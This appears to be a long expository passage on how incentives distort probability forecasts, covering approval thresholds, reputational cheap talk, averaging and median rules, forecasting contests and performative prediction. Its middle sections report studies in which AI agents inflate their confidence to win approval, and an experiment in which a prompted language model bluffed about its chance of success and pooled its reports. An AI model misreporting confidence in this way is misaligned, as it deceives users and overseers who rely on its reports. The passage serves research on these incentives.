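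The reports themselves are much less informative. If all beliefs are equally common, 30% of agents report exactly 0.70, and only 55% of their proposals would succeed. Recalibration can change 0.70 to 0.55, but it can't separate an agent whose belief is 0.41 from one whose belief is 0.69.

This matters only if someone uses the report for another purpose. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast an approval gate, where nobody needs the number afterwards, with a triage score that a clinician also reads or a risk estimate that sets an insurance premium. Even a clinician who understands the bar can tell only that a report of 0.70 reflects a belief between 0.4 and 0.7.

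An analyst who recalibrates the reports can also accidentally lower the bar. The record contains honest reports below 0.40 and a cluster at 0.70 that succeeds 55% of the time, with nothing in between. If the analyst fills the gap with a straight line, a report of 0.60 is corrected to 0.50, which is above the break-even probability. If the overseer then approves every corrected forecast above 0.40, the effective bar drops to about 0.40, and agents with beliefs as low as 0.10 start inflating their reports to reach it.

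### How steeply approval must rise

An overseer may dislike a rule that never approves a report of 0.69 but always approves one of 0.70. The chance of approval can instead rise gradually, provided that it rises fast enough near the bar. Consider an agent that believes the probability is slightly above 0.4. At a report of 0.7, its squared penalty grows at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it can reduce the penalty by reporting slightly less. To prevent this, the loss in expected approval value must be at least as large as the reduction in penalty. Since approval is worth 0.09, the chance of approval must rise at a rate of at least 0.6/0.09, or about 6.67 percentage points for each extra percentage point of reported probability.

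Lovén and Tarkoma call this rate the *critical slope*. A rule under which approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.55 to 100% at 0.70 has exactly this slope and produces the same reports and decisions as the sudden jump. They prove that no rule with a lower maximum slope can make every decision correctly. A rule that levels off smoothly as it approaches 100% also fails, however steep it is lower down, because agents lose less score by stopping where approval has almost stopped rising.

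With gentler rules, the overseer makes some mistakes. If the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.40 to 100% at 0.70, which is half the critical slope, agents with beliefs between 0.325 and 0.55 report 0.15 more than they believe. An agent that believes 0.35 reports 0.50 and is approved a third of the time, although the overseer would rather refuse it. One that believes 0.45 reports 0.60 and is wrongly refused a third of the time.

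These mistakes do little harm because they involve proposals close to break-even. If beliefs are equally common, the overseer's average gain falls from 0.180 to 0.177 per proposal. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when the slope is only slightly too low, the smallest achievable loss is proportional to the cube of the shortfall.

The gentler rule also preserves some of the information that was lost before. Reports between 0.475 and 0.70 now correspond to different beliefs, which anyone who knows the rule can recover by subtracting 0.15. Only beliefs from 0.55 to 0.70 still lead to the same report, and that range is half as wide as before. An overseer whose colleagues also rely on the reports might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions in exchange for this information.

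### Can the overseer keep to the bar and set it correctly?

The bar works only if the overseer is willing to refuse a report of 0.60, even though an honest 0.60 would be well worth approving. If agents expect the overseer to give in, those with lower beliefs will report 0.60 too. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the overseer announces its rule first and sticks to it. They note that without this commitment, a straight-line rule still can't sort the proposals correctly, but the position of the bar can change.

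For example, if all beliefs are equally common, the overseer can maintain any bar from 0.55 to 0.70 without commitment, as long as it suspects that unexpected reports below the bar come from weak proposals. With a bar of 0.55, agents with beliefs from 0.25 to 0.55 all report 0.55. Their average chance of success is 0.40, so the overseer is only just willing to approve them. The overseer gains about 0.169 per proposal on average, compared with 0.180 when it can commit to a bar of 0.70.

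The overseer also needs to know v, the value agents place on approval, because under the Brier score the correct bar is 0.4 + √v. Suppose it sets the bar at 0.70. If v is actually 0.16, agents with beliefs between 0.30 and 0.40 inflate their reports to reach the bar, and the overseer wrongly approves their proposals. If v is only 0.04, agents with beliefs between 0.40 and 0.50 don't inflate their reports, and the overseer wrongly refuses their proposals. Either mistake reduces the gain by 0.005 per proposal, which is less than 3%. A moderately wrong estimate of v is tolerable, but if agents value approval differently, no single bar is right for all of them.

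The right bar also depends on the score. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples, the score penalizes exaggeration more heavily than the Brier score does. The right bar is then 0.622, and using 0.70 instead loses about 0.0036 per proposal. The overseer doesn't need to know how common different beliefs are, because the right bar depends only on the break-even probability, the score and v.

If v exceeds 0.36, an agent with a belief of 0.4 gains by claiming certainty, and no approval threshold is high enough to deter it. The overseer can then approve only a random share of the agents that report 1. When v is 0.72, approving half of them reduces the expected benefit of claiming certainty just enough to deter everyone with a belief below 0.4, but it also halves the overseer's gain. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because a false claim of certainty risks an infinite penalty.

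A developer may partly control how much an AI agent values approval. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that if a reward model rewards both accuracy and getting permission, the developer can put more weight on accuracy. If v falls from 0.09 to 0.01, the correct bar falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Only beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5 then pool, and the overseer approves the same proposals as before.

They also show that a charge equal to the value of approval, as in Boutilier's remedy, would make the reports honest without improving the decisions. An agent with no money and a reward fixed during training can't pay such a charge.

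They also assume that every report receives a score, even if it leads to a refusal. In practice, a refused action may never happen, leaving no outcome to score. Relying on the forecaster's reputation has the same weakness when nobody scores its reports.

### Reputation as the only restraint

Many forecasters receive no score but want people to think well of them, which can itself give them a reason to misreport. Economists call this *reputational cheap talk*, after a 2006 paper by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen.

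Suppose an expert receives a private signal about tomorrow's weather. The signal is right 90% of the time if the expert is skilled and 50% of the time if not. The two cases are equally likely, and nobody, including the expert, knows which is true. It rains on 20% of days, and today the signal points to rain. Signals are right 70% of the time on average, so the chance of rain is now about 37%.

An observer who takes reports at face value will raise the probability that the expert is skilled from 50% to 64% after a correct call and lower it to 17% after a wrong one. An expert whose signal points to rain therefore protects their reputation better by predicting a dry day, which still has a 63% chance of being right. An expert whose signal points to a dry day makes the same prediction, so the observer can't tell from the report which signal the expert saw. If it rained on half of all days, a rain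 signal would make rain 70% likely, and the honest prediction would also be the one more likely to be right.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a forecaster whose honesty is also in doubt, and whose client may never see how a forecast would have turned out. The client is a user with two tasks to complete, one after the other. A completed task is worth 1. Doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds, while delegating it to an AI agent costs 0.10 and may fail. Delegation is therefore worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. (These are the values from their experiment, and the theory covers others.)

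Each task is either easy, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. The agent knows which, and it reports either high or low confidence. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent reports what it knows, while a strategic one wants only the fee, which it receives whenever the user delegates, even if it fails the task. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, but she updates her beliefs after each report and each outcome she sees.

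In the second round, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it always claims high confidence if doing so wins the fee and reporting low confidence doesn't. In the first round, a user who expected every agent to be honest would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, provided that the players don't settle on a second-round outcome when both would prefer another.

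### How override hides the evidence

If the user does the task herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. A strategic agent facing a hard task can therefore protect its record by getting the user to override it. Overrides also leave an analyst without the data needed for recalibration, because outcomes exist only for reports that the user trusted.

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which this kind of hidden evidence can shut down a market. Customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his efforts to look good can eventually lead them to stop hiring anyone.

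In the Confidence Game, the usual distortion is to overstate confidence. Let δ be the weight that the agent puts on the first round's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second's. Suppose that one failure would end the user's trust. A bluff on a hard task wins the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second, so it is worthwhile when

δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 0.46.

An agent this impatient bluffs on every hard task, while a more patient one bluffs on only some of them. The patient agent can't stop altogether, because the user would then blame failures on bad luck and bluffing would again carry no penalty. If the user already trusts the agent enough to overlook a failure, it bluffs every time, however patient it is. Believing that an agent is honest can therefore encourage it to bluff.

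Agents may also under-report their confidence, but only if the user treats a low report as a better sign than a high one. Suppose the user thinks that 30% of agents are honest and 70% are able, and that δ is 0.25. In one equilibrium, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 58% of hard ones. The chance of success is then 53% after a high report and 61% after a low one, so the user delegates only after low reports. Strategic agents claim high confidence on hard tasks to be rejected, so that the user doesn't see them fail.

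Honest agents make this reversal harder to sustain because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, and that it always occurs alongside over-reporting. Under-reporting also requires both sides to have settled on reading the reports backwards, so it seems much less likely in practice than ordinary exaggeration.

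### A language model plays the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to GPT-OSS-120B, the same open model that Turtel and colleagues trained to forecast, and the user's role to a mathematical rule. The prompt included the payoffs, the user's beliefs about the agent and the true chance of success on the task, which was either 0.85 or 0.15. It also described the model as a strategic, high-ability agent whose report need not match the truth. Because the prompt included the true probability, poor calibration couldn't explain a false report.

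The experiment covered 25 combinations of user beliefs and four values of δ, with about 4,000 reports. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On easy tasks it did so 98% of the time, so it almost never under-reported.

The theory predicts bluffing on every hard task when the user trusts the agent and δ is 0.65, but the model bluffed on 72% of them. Before each report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each choice, and these estimates explain much of the gap. When delegation was certain to follow a confident report, the model put its chance at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when the user's trust was secure. The model chose the report with the higher payoff by its own estimates 95% of the time, so its restraint came mostly from underestimating the user's trust. A model that judged this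 trust more accurately might therefore bluff more.

The amount of bluffing also depended on the prompt's wording. The 56% comes from the version with the least bluffing, and another version that Arghal and colleagues compared with the theory produced 86%. These results show that the model will misreport when a prompt gives it a strategic role and a reason to do so, but nobody trained the model on these payoffs, so we can't conclude that training with such a reward would produce the same behaviour.

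### The same model on real questions

In a second test, the model judged its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as part of the game, which gave 1,088 paired answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
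| Extra confidence when right | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers and the rest from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not identify why the game made the answers worse. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user. The doubled gap is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration than it first appears.

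The loss of information is clearer. In the game, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well as its plain confidence did. The model also pooled its reports, reporting exactly 1.0 in 56% of cases. When its plain confidence was below 0.60, it reported at least 0.60 in the game 65% of the time.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues also estimated how much a user would lose at the bluffing rates from the first test. They define the gains from delegation as the difference between having an honest agent and having no agent. Averaged over all the cases in the experiment, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of those gains.

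Users cannot recover 71% of this loss, or about 48% of the total gains, because hard and easy tasks produced the same report. A user who knew how often strategic agents bluff and how common each kind of agent is could recover the rest, about 20% of the total gains, by trusting confident reports less. But if most agents are able, a user who knows only the bluffing rate and underestimates the agents' ability rejects too many good offers, and can end up worse off than one who believes every report.

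The 68% estimate depends on several assumptions. Only first-round reports come from the model, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. It also applies the same bluffing rate to less able agents, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it had low ability. However, the prompt that led to the least informative reports raised the estimate to 85%. The finding that most of the loss is unrecoverable follows from pooling, so it is easier to generalise than the exact total.

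### People with a reputation to protect

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested reputational cheap talk in an experiment with human participants. A reporter received private information about an uncertain outcome and sent a message to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the outcome and judged how well informed the reporter was. Reporters wanted to be judged well informed. The experimenters varied how predictable the outcome was, which changes the incentive to misreport in the same way as the frequency of rain does in the weather example.

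As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was harder to predict. But many reported truthfully even when their incentives favoured the safe prediction, and many misreported when honesty could have been an equilibrium. Like the language model, people responded to the incentives in roughly the predicted direction, but only partly.

Reporters may have been truthful partly because they disliked lying, which acts like the lying costs discussed earlier, and partly because the evaluators were hard to predict and slow to work out what reporters were doing. When a computer with a fixed rule replaced the human evaluators in a simpler version, reporters learned to give the reports that earned the best evaluations. Truthful reports did so when the outcome was highly uncertain and the computer's rule treated reports as truthful.

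## What happens when reports are combined with other forecasters' reports?

Many decision makers combine several forecasts by averaging them, taking the median, or gradually giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records. Each forecaster then has to anticipate the other forecasters' reports as well as the decision maker's response.

### A tug-of-war over an average

Suppose two forecasters each report a number between 0 and 1, and the average of their reports determines the share of a fund that a decision maker invests. One forecaster wants the share to be 0.4 and the other wants 0.8. If each reports the share it wants, the decision maker invests 0.6 of the fund.

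The first forecaster can do better by reporting 0, because the average of 0 and 0.8 is 0.4. The second would then have to report 1.6 to bring the average to 0.8, so it reports 1, the highest number allowed. The first would now like to report −0.2, but the lowest number allowed is 0, so it stays there. Neither can do better by changing its report, and the decision is 0.5.

Two forecasters whose desired decisions are on opposite sides of 0.5 always report 0 and 1, whatever exact decisions they want, so this is pooling. If both want more than 0.5, the average of their reports equals the more moderate forecaster's desired decision. For example, if they want 0.6 and 0.8, they report 0.2 and 1, which average to 0.6.

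Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, study a larger version of this problem. One of their examples is a corporate board whose members each score one aspect of a project, such as its cost or its risk. The board then averages the scores to decide how much to invest. Everyone agrees that the decision should reflect the average of the true scores, but each member also has a known bias for or against the project. With n members, the best exaggeration for each is

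n × (own bias) − (the sum of the others' expected exaggerations).

The first term contains n because each report has only 1/n of the weight. The second term is *counter-exaggeration*, which offsets the other members' exaggeration. If two members have biases of +0.05 and −0.05, the supporter adds 0.10, the opponent responds by subtracting 0.20, the supporter then adds 0.30, and so on without end. Rausser and colleagues prove that only a limit on the allowed reports can stop this.

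Suppose true scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and reports must also be between 0 and 1. Under their equations, each of these two members exaggerates by 0.447, although each wants to move the decision by only 0.05. The supporter reports 1 for every true score above 0.55, and the opponent reports 0 for every true score below 0.45. The decision's average squared error is 0.010, compared with zero if both members reported honestly and 0.042 if the board ignored the reports and always chose 0.5.

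Allowing a wider range of reports doesn't help. If the members can report anything from −1 to 2, each exaggerates by 1.447, the same 45% of scores end up at a limit, and the decisions don't change. Rausser and colleagues prove this for a broad class of such games, and show that a range narrower than that of the true scores makes the outcome worse. More scores end up at a limit when there are more members or when their biases differ more.

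Their main real-world example is LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The calculation drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Banks had a stake in the result, and charges of manipulation led to large settlements.

### When a median removes the incentive

Suppose three forecasters want decisions of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the decision maker uses the median report. If all three report what they want, the decision is 0.7. The first forecaster would prefer a lower number, but reporting 0 leaves the median at 0.7, and reporting anything above 0.7 raises it. Similarly, the third would prefer a higher number but can only lower the median by changing its report. The second already has what it wants. The same argument works for any odd number of reports, and no forecaster needs to guess what the others will report.

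With two forecasters, the usual median is the average of their reports. The decision maker can instead add a fixed report of 0.5 and take the median of the three numbers. If the forecasters want decisions of 0.4 and 0.8, the result is 0.5. This is the same result as when each tried to pull the average toward the decision they wanted, but now both can report that decision.

This result has three limits. The median gets forecasters to state the decision they want, which may differ from what they believe. If they all want the number to be 0.05 too high, the median will be too. Most forecasters also can't affect the median, so they lose nothing by reporting carelessly.

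The argument also assumes that learning the other reports wouldn't change what a forecaster wants. On the corporate board it would, because each member cares about the average of all the true scores. If a member's report is the median, that is evidence about the others' scores, and the member should take this possibility into account before reporting. Rausser and colleagues describe a similar result from David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1996), who found that in majority votes, voters with a shared aim rarely do best by voting for what their own information favours.

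Even when reports are honest, their median can be less accurate than their average. If forecasters' errors are independent and normally distributed, the error variance of the median of many reports is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the average. The median of 100 reports is then about as accurate as the average of 64. The median can be more accurate when a few reports are wildly wrong, since these can change the average a lot but barely affect the median. Francis Galton found that the median guess in a contest to guess the weight of an ox was within 1% of the correct weight (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*).

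### Compensating for a poor rule

Forecasters may all want the combined forecast to be accurate but know that the decision maker combines reports badly. A common mistake is to count shared information more than once.

Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and have both read the same report, which favours an event by 3 to 1. Each also has private evidence, independent of the other's, that favours it by 2 to 1, so each believes the odds are 6 to 1. If a decision maker treats the two forecasts as independent and multiplies their odds, the result is 36 to 1. The correct odds are 12 to 1 (3 × 2 × 2), because the shared report should be counted only once.

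| What the forecasters do | Odds they report | Combined forecast | Excess Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 6 and 6 | 0.973 | 0.0025 |
| One leaves out the shared report | 6 and 2 | 0.923 | 0 |
| Both leave it out | 2 and 2 | 0.800 | 0.0151 |

A single forecaster who understands that the shared evidence is being counted more than once can correct the mistake completely. If two forecasters each do so independently, the combined forecast leaves out the shared evidence entirely, which is about six times as bad as leaving the mistake alone. The result is worse with three such forecasters, because each would remove two copies of the shared evidence, or six in total, when the rule counts only three. The combined forecast would then be 0.23 when the right answer is 0.96.

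Excessive extremizing creates a similar problem. Suppose five forecasters all believe 0.8, and the decision maker averages their log odds and multiplies the result by √3 when no correction was needed. If each forecaster divides its own log odds by √3, all five report 0.69 and the combined forecast is 0.8. But a forecaster who expects the other four to report honestly has to offset the extremizing of all five reports, so its best report is 0.18. If all five reason this way, the combined forecast is 0.06.

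Whether compensation helps therefore depends more on knowing what the other forecasters will do than on understanding the rule. The forecasters could agree that each will make only its own share of the correction. They could also tell the decision maker that the rule is wrong, which is simpler, since everyone wants the same result.

### Competing for a prize

A contest combines reports differently, by using them to pick a winner. When only the best score wins, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9 does better to report more than 0.9, as the opening section explained. People act on such incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who built a model of his competitors' submissions and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

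They also prove that no contest with a deterministic rule can make honesty the single best choice for every set of beliefs. If the rivals' reports are fixed, a forecaster's own report determines only which combinations of outcomes would make that forecaster win. There are finitely many sets of winning combinations but infinitely many possible reports, so at least two different reports must win in the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to report it rather than the other.

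Their solution is a lottery. If there are n forecasters and each has a score of 1 minus its Brier penalty, each wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only that forecaster's score, so the best report is the same as under the Brier score alone. In the example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting honestly against a rival who reports 0.9, but only 48.5% of the time by reporting 1.

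The most accurate forecaster is always more likely to win the contest than any other. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters, no other truthful contest selects the better forecaster more often, under mild conditions. But the advantage is small. If the true probability is 0.8, the forecaster who reports it wins 50.5% of the time, and with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n.

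A contest with many events can hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but this can take a very large number of events. If every event has a probability of 0.8, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while the other always reports 0.9, the first needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of winning. Choosing the winner by total score would take about 170 events if both still reported honestly.

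### Why other forecasters' information matters

A contest that seems truthful can reward misreporting once forecasters consider what their rivals know. Witkowski and colleagues give an example of a different lottery with four forecasters, which multiplies a forecaster's score by a factor that rises with the reports of two others. If those reports were fixed numbers, the factor would be the same whether or not the event happened, and honesty would be optimal.

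In the example, the first forecaster receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the others receive signals that are right 70% of the time. The event starts with even odds. When the first forecaster's signal favours the event, its belief is 0.8. It also knows that its rivals will tend to report higher numbers if the event is going to happen. The multiplying factor therefore averages 0.600 if the event happens and 0.448 if it doesn't. Accuracy matters more in the first case, so the forecaster shifts its report towards the event. It minimises

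0.8 × 0.600 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × 0.448 × r²,

and the best report is 75/89, or about 0.843.

This distortion multiplies the odds of every belief by the same number, 1.34, so someone who knew the set-up could reverse it. The truthful lottery avoids it because it subtracts the rivals' scores instead of multiplying by anything that depends on their reports. Dividing by the rivals' scores would also distort reports. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.5, its rival reports 1, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total score. The forecaster wins 71% of the time by reporting 0.5 and 74% of the time by reporting 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster wins with either report, so only its score when the event happens affects its chance of winning.

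### Contests in practice

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either the lottery or a later alternative that adds random noise when choosing the winner. They think one important reason is that organisers dislike randomness. They also cite Rafael Frongillo and colleagues (2021), who showed that with n forecasters, the number of events a contest needs to identify a good one grows in proportion to n log n under the lottery, but only to log n under ordinary scoring if reports are honest. With the noise-based alternative, the number also grows in proportion to log n, but reports are only approximately honest.

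Srinivasan and colleagues propose a contest without randomness. It scores each forecaster's prediction on a question against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, which an algorithm has fitted to the outcomes of the other questions. If an event with a 5% probability happens, a forecaster who reported 6% would score badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted forecasters' performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

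They prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the contest scores forecasters against the true probabilities, under assumptions about how forecasters' information is distributed. They haven't proved this for scoring against a combined forecast, which would be used in practice, and they describe the incentives in that case as hard to analyse. One concern is that a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 but expects the others' combined forecast to be 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7, which withholds the information that the others lack.

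### When exaggeration helps the crowd

Contests for the closest numerical forecast also reward exaggeration, in a form that is easier to undo. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, a large number of forecasters predict a quantity such as economic growth. They share public information, and each also has a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. If the precision of the public information is ν and that of the signal is τ, the honest weight on the signal is τ/(τ + ν). In the contest's equilibrium, the weight is

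C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is always larger.

When public information and a forecaster's own signal are equally precise, an honest forecast gives the signal a weight of 0.5, and a forecast made to win a contest gives it 0.618. If public information points to growth of 2% and the signal points to 4%, the honest forecast is 3.0% and the contest forecast is 3.24%. Moving slightly above 3.0% hardly reduces the chance of being right, but it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize, because most forecasts are close to the public figure.

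Each signal leads to a different distorted forecast, so a reader who knows the weights can work back from a forecast of 3.24% to the signal and the honest forecast of 3.0%. The concern for reputation described in the previous section pushes forecasts the other way, towards the public figure. When forecasters care about both, Marinovic and colleagues find that the two effects cancel only at one exact balance. If reputation matters too much, forecasts no longer fully reveal the signals. Marinovic and colleagues describe the evidence from financial analysts as mixed. Two studies of analysts' forecasts found exaggeration, while a study of their stock recommendations found signs of herding.

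*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) shows that this kind of exaggeration makes the average forecast more accurate than honest reporting would. Private errors tend to cancel in an average, but every honest forecast contains the same public information, so the average gives it too much weight through the same double-counting as before. Exaggerating private signals partly corrects for this.

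In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, for example, if growth is 4%, a large crowd's signals will average about 4%. The average honest forecast is then 3.0%, and the average contest forecast is 3.24%. The contest reduces the squared error of the crowd's average forecast by 42%.

Competitive exaggeration is most useful to decision makers who take a plain average without correcting for the information forecasters share. A decision maker who knows that the forecasters are honest can double the average's distance from the public figure of 2% and get exactly the right answer, 4%. Applying the same correction to the contest forecasts gives 4.47%, which is too high, but a decision maker who knows the contest weight can avoid this by dividing the distance by 0.618 instead of doubling it. Witkowski and colleagues also note that the best methods for combining forecasts consistently outperform plain averages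 and can make use of honest reports.

### Competing for weight in a learning algorithm

A decision maker who receives forecasts regularly can use an algorithm to adjust how much to trust each forecaster. A standard method gives each forecaster a weight and, after each outcome, multiplies it by e^(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning. Forecasters who want influence will try to maximise their expected weight, which isn't the same as minimising their expected loss. With the Brier score and η = 1, a forecaster who believes 0.8 maximises their expected weight by reporting about 0.90. With η = 0.1, the best report is 0.81, so slower learning reduces the distortion.

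Multiplying the weight by (1 − η × loss) solves this, since the expected weight is then highest when the expected loss is lowest. But forecasters usually care about their share of the total weight, which also depends on how the others do. A rule that multiplies each share by

1 + η × (weighted average loss − own loss)

keeps the shares adding up to 1 and makes an honest report the best way to increase the next share. It works for the same reason as the truthful lottery, because each forecaster's new share falls in a straight line as its own loss rises.

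Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) trace the research on this problem in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers (2017) studied "selfish experts" who want to maximise their weight before the algorithm converts weights into shares. Rupert Freeman and colleagues (2020) studied experts who want the algorithm to select them, and proved performance guarantees for truthful algorithms when experts care only about the next round. But if an expert wants to rank first at the end, honesty in the first round may not be optimal, because under the rule above its share after two rounds is no longer a straight-line function of its first loss.

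### The cost of exact truthfulness

Komiyama and colleagues give the first algorithm that makes honesty strictly optimal for experts who care about any future round and still learns to do as well as the best expert. They measure performance by *regret*, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single expert. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the algorithm's average loss per round approaches the best expert's or falls below it.

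Before each new forecast, the algorithm picks an expert at random for each past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, breaking ties at random. More accurate experts collect fewer points on average, and an honest report minimises an expert's chance of getting a point.

With N experts and T rounds, the algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to √(TN) × log T. If experts were always honest, the best possible algorithm would have regret proportional to √(T log N). For 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(log N) is about 2.1, so the bound is nearly five times as large even without the log T factor. Komiyama and colleagues think a better proof could remove that factor. They suspect that any exactly truthful algorithm must have regret of at least order √(TN), but they haven't proved it.

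The extra regret arises because the algorithm uses only one expert's loss from each past round. Drawing a penalty point separately for every expert would use more information, but it can provably reward misreporting, even with two experts and two rounds. Regret is higher still when the algorithm receives only the report of the expert it selects. The paper's truthful algorithm for that case has regret of order T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T, so it learns more slowly.

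These guarantees, like those of the contest that holds a lottery for each event, require each expert to treat the rounds as independent. Komiyama and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose your only rival reports 0.9 in the first round, while you think the event's probability is 0.8. You also think you can win only if your rival does badly in this round, in which case you expect them to keep doing badly. Your rival does badly if the event doesn't happen, so your first report matters only in that case, and your best report is 0.

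## What happens when the corrected forecast changes the outcome?

A forecast of a bank run, a traffic jam or an epidemic can change what people do, and so change the probability it describes. The scoring results so far assumed that this doesn't happen. With these performative forecasts, a strictly proper score can reward an inaccurate number, and a correction also changes the event.

### Can a public forecast come true?

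The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and make it wrong. If the forecaster adjusted for that reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

The standard reply is that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani gave this reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain it with a graph in *Performative Prediction*. Let f(q) be the event's probability after the forecaster publishes q, and plot f(q) against q. The curve starts at 0 or above and ends at 1 or below, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line where f(q) = q. A forecast at such a point is called a *fixed point*,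 and it is still accurate after its own influence is counted.

Repeated adjustment may never reach the fixed point. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam, so that publishing a probability q of a jam makes the actual chance 1 − q. A forecaster who publishes 0.8 sees jams 20% of the time, switches to 0.2, sees jams 80% of the time and switches back. The fixed point is 0.5, which would have been accurate from the start. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem depended on such a sequence converging, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it.

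To find the fixed point directly, the forecaster must know f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q, the fixed point is 1/3. If people give the forecast half as much weight, so that f(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q, the fixed point is 0.25, and publishing 1/3 leads to a probability of about 0.27.

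There may also be no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise always occur. A forecast above 50% makes the probability 0%, while any other forecast makes it 100%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps like this are common because decision makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

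A forecaster can deal with the jumps by randomising. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can find randomised forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, however people respond. In the Covid example, the forecaster could publish 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. There would then be many cases half the time, so the forecasts would pass any test that treats the two numbers almost alike. But someone who compared the two forecasts would notice that many cases always follow 0.50 and never follow 0.51.

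Perdomo also shows that calibrated performative forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose people respond to a forecast of q in a way that makes the event happen with probability q, so that f(q) = q. Publishing 0.5 for every event is then perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but publishing 0 or 1 would be right every time.

### Why a proper score can reward an inaccurate forecast

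Take f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q again, and suppose the forecaster knows this. Its expected Brier penalty is the squared error plus the difficulty of the event:

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.2 + 0.2q².

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Squared error | Difficulty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The fixed point is accurate, but publishing 0 scores better because a lower forecast makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error. A forecast with no influence cannot change how hard the event is to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call influencing the outcome in this way *steering*, and distinguish it from *learning*, which means predicting well under current conditions.

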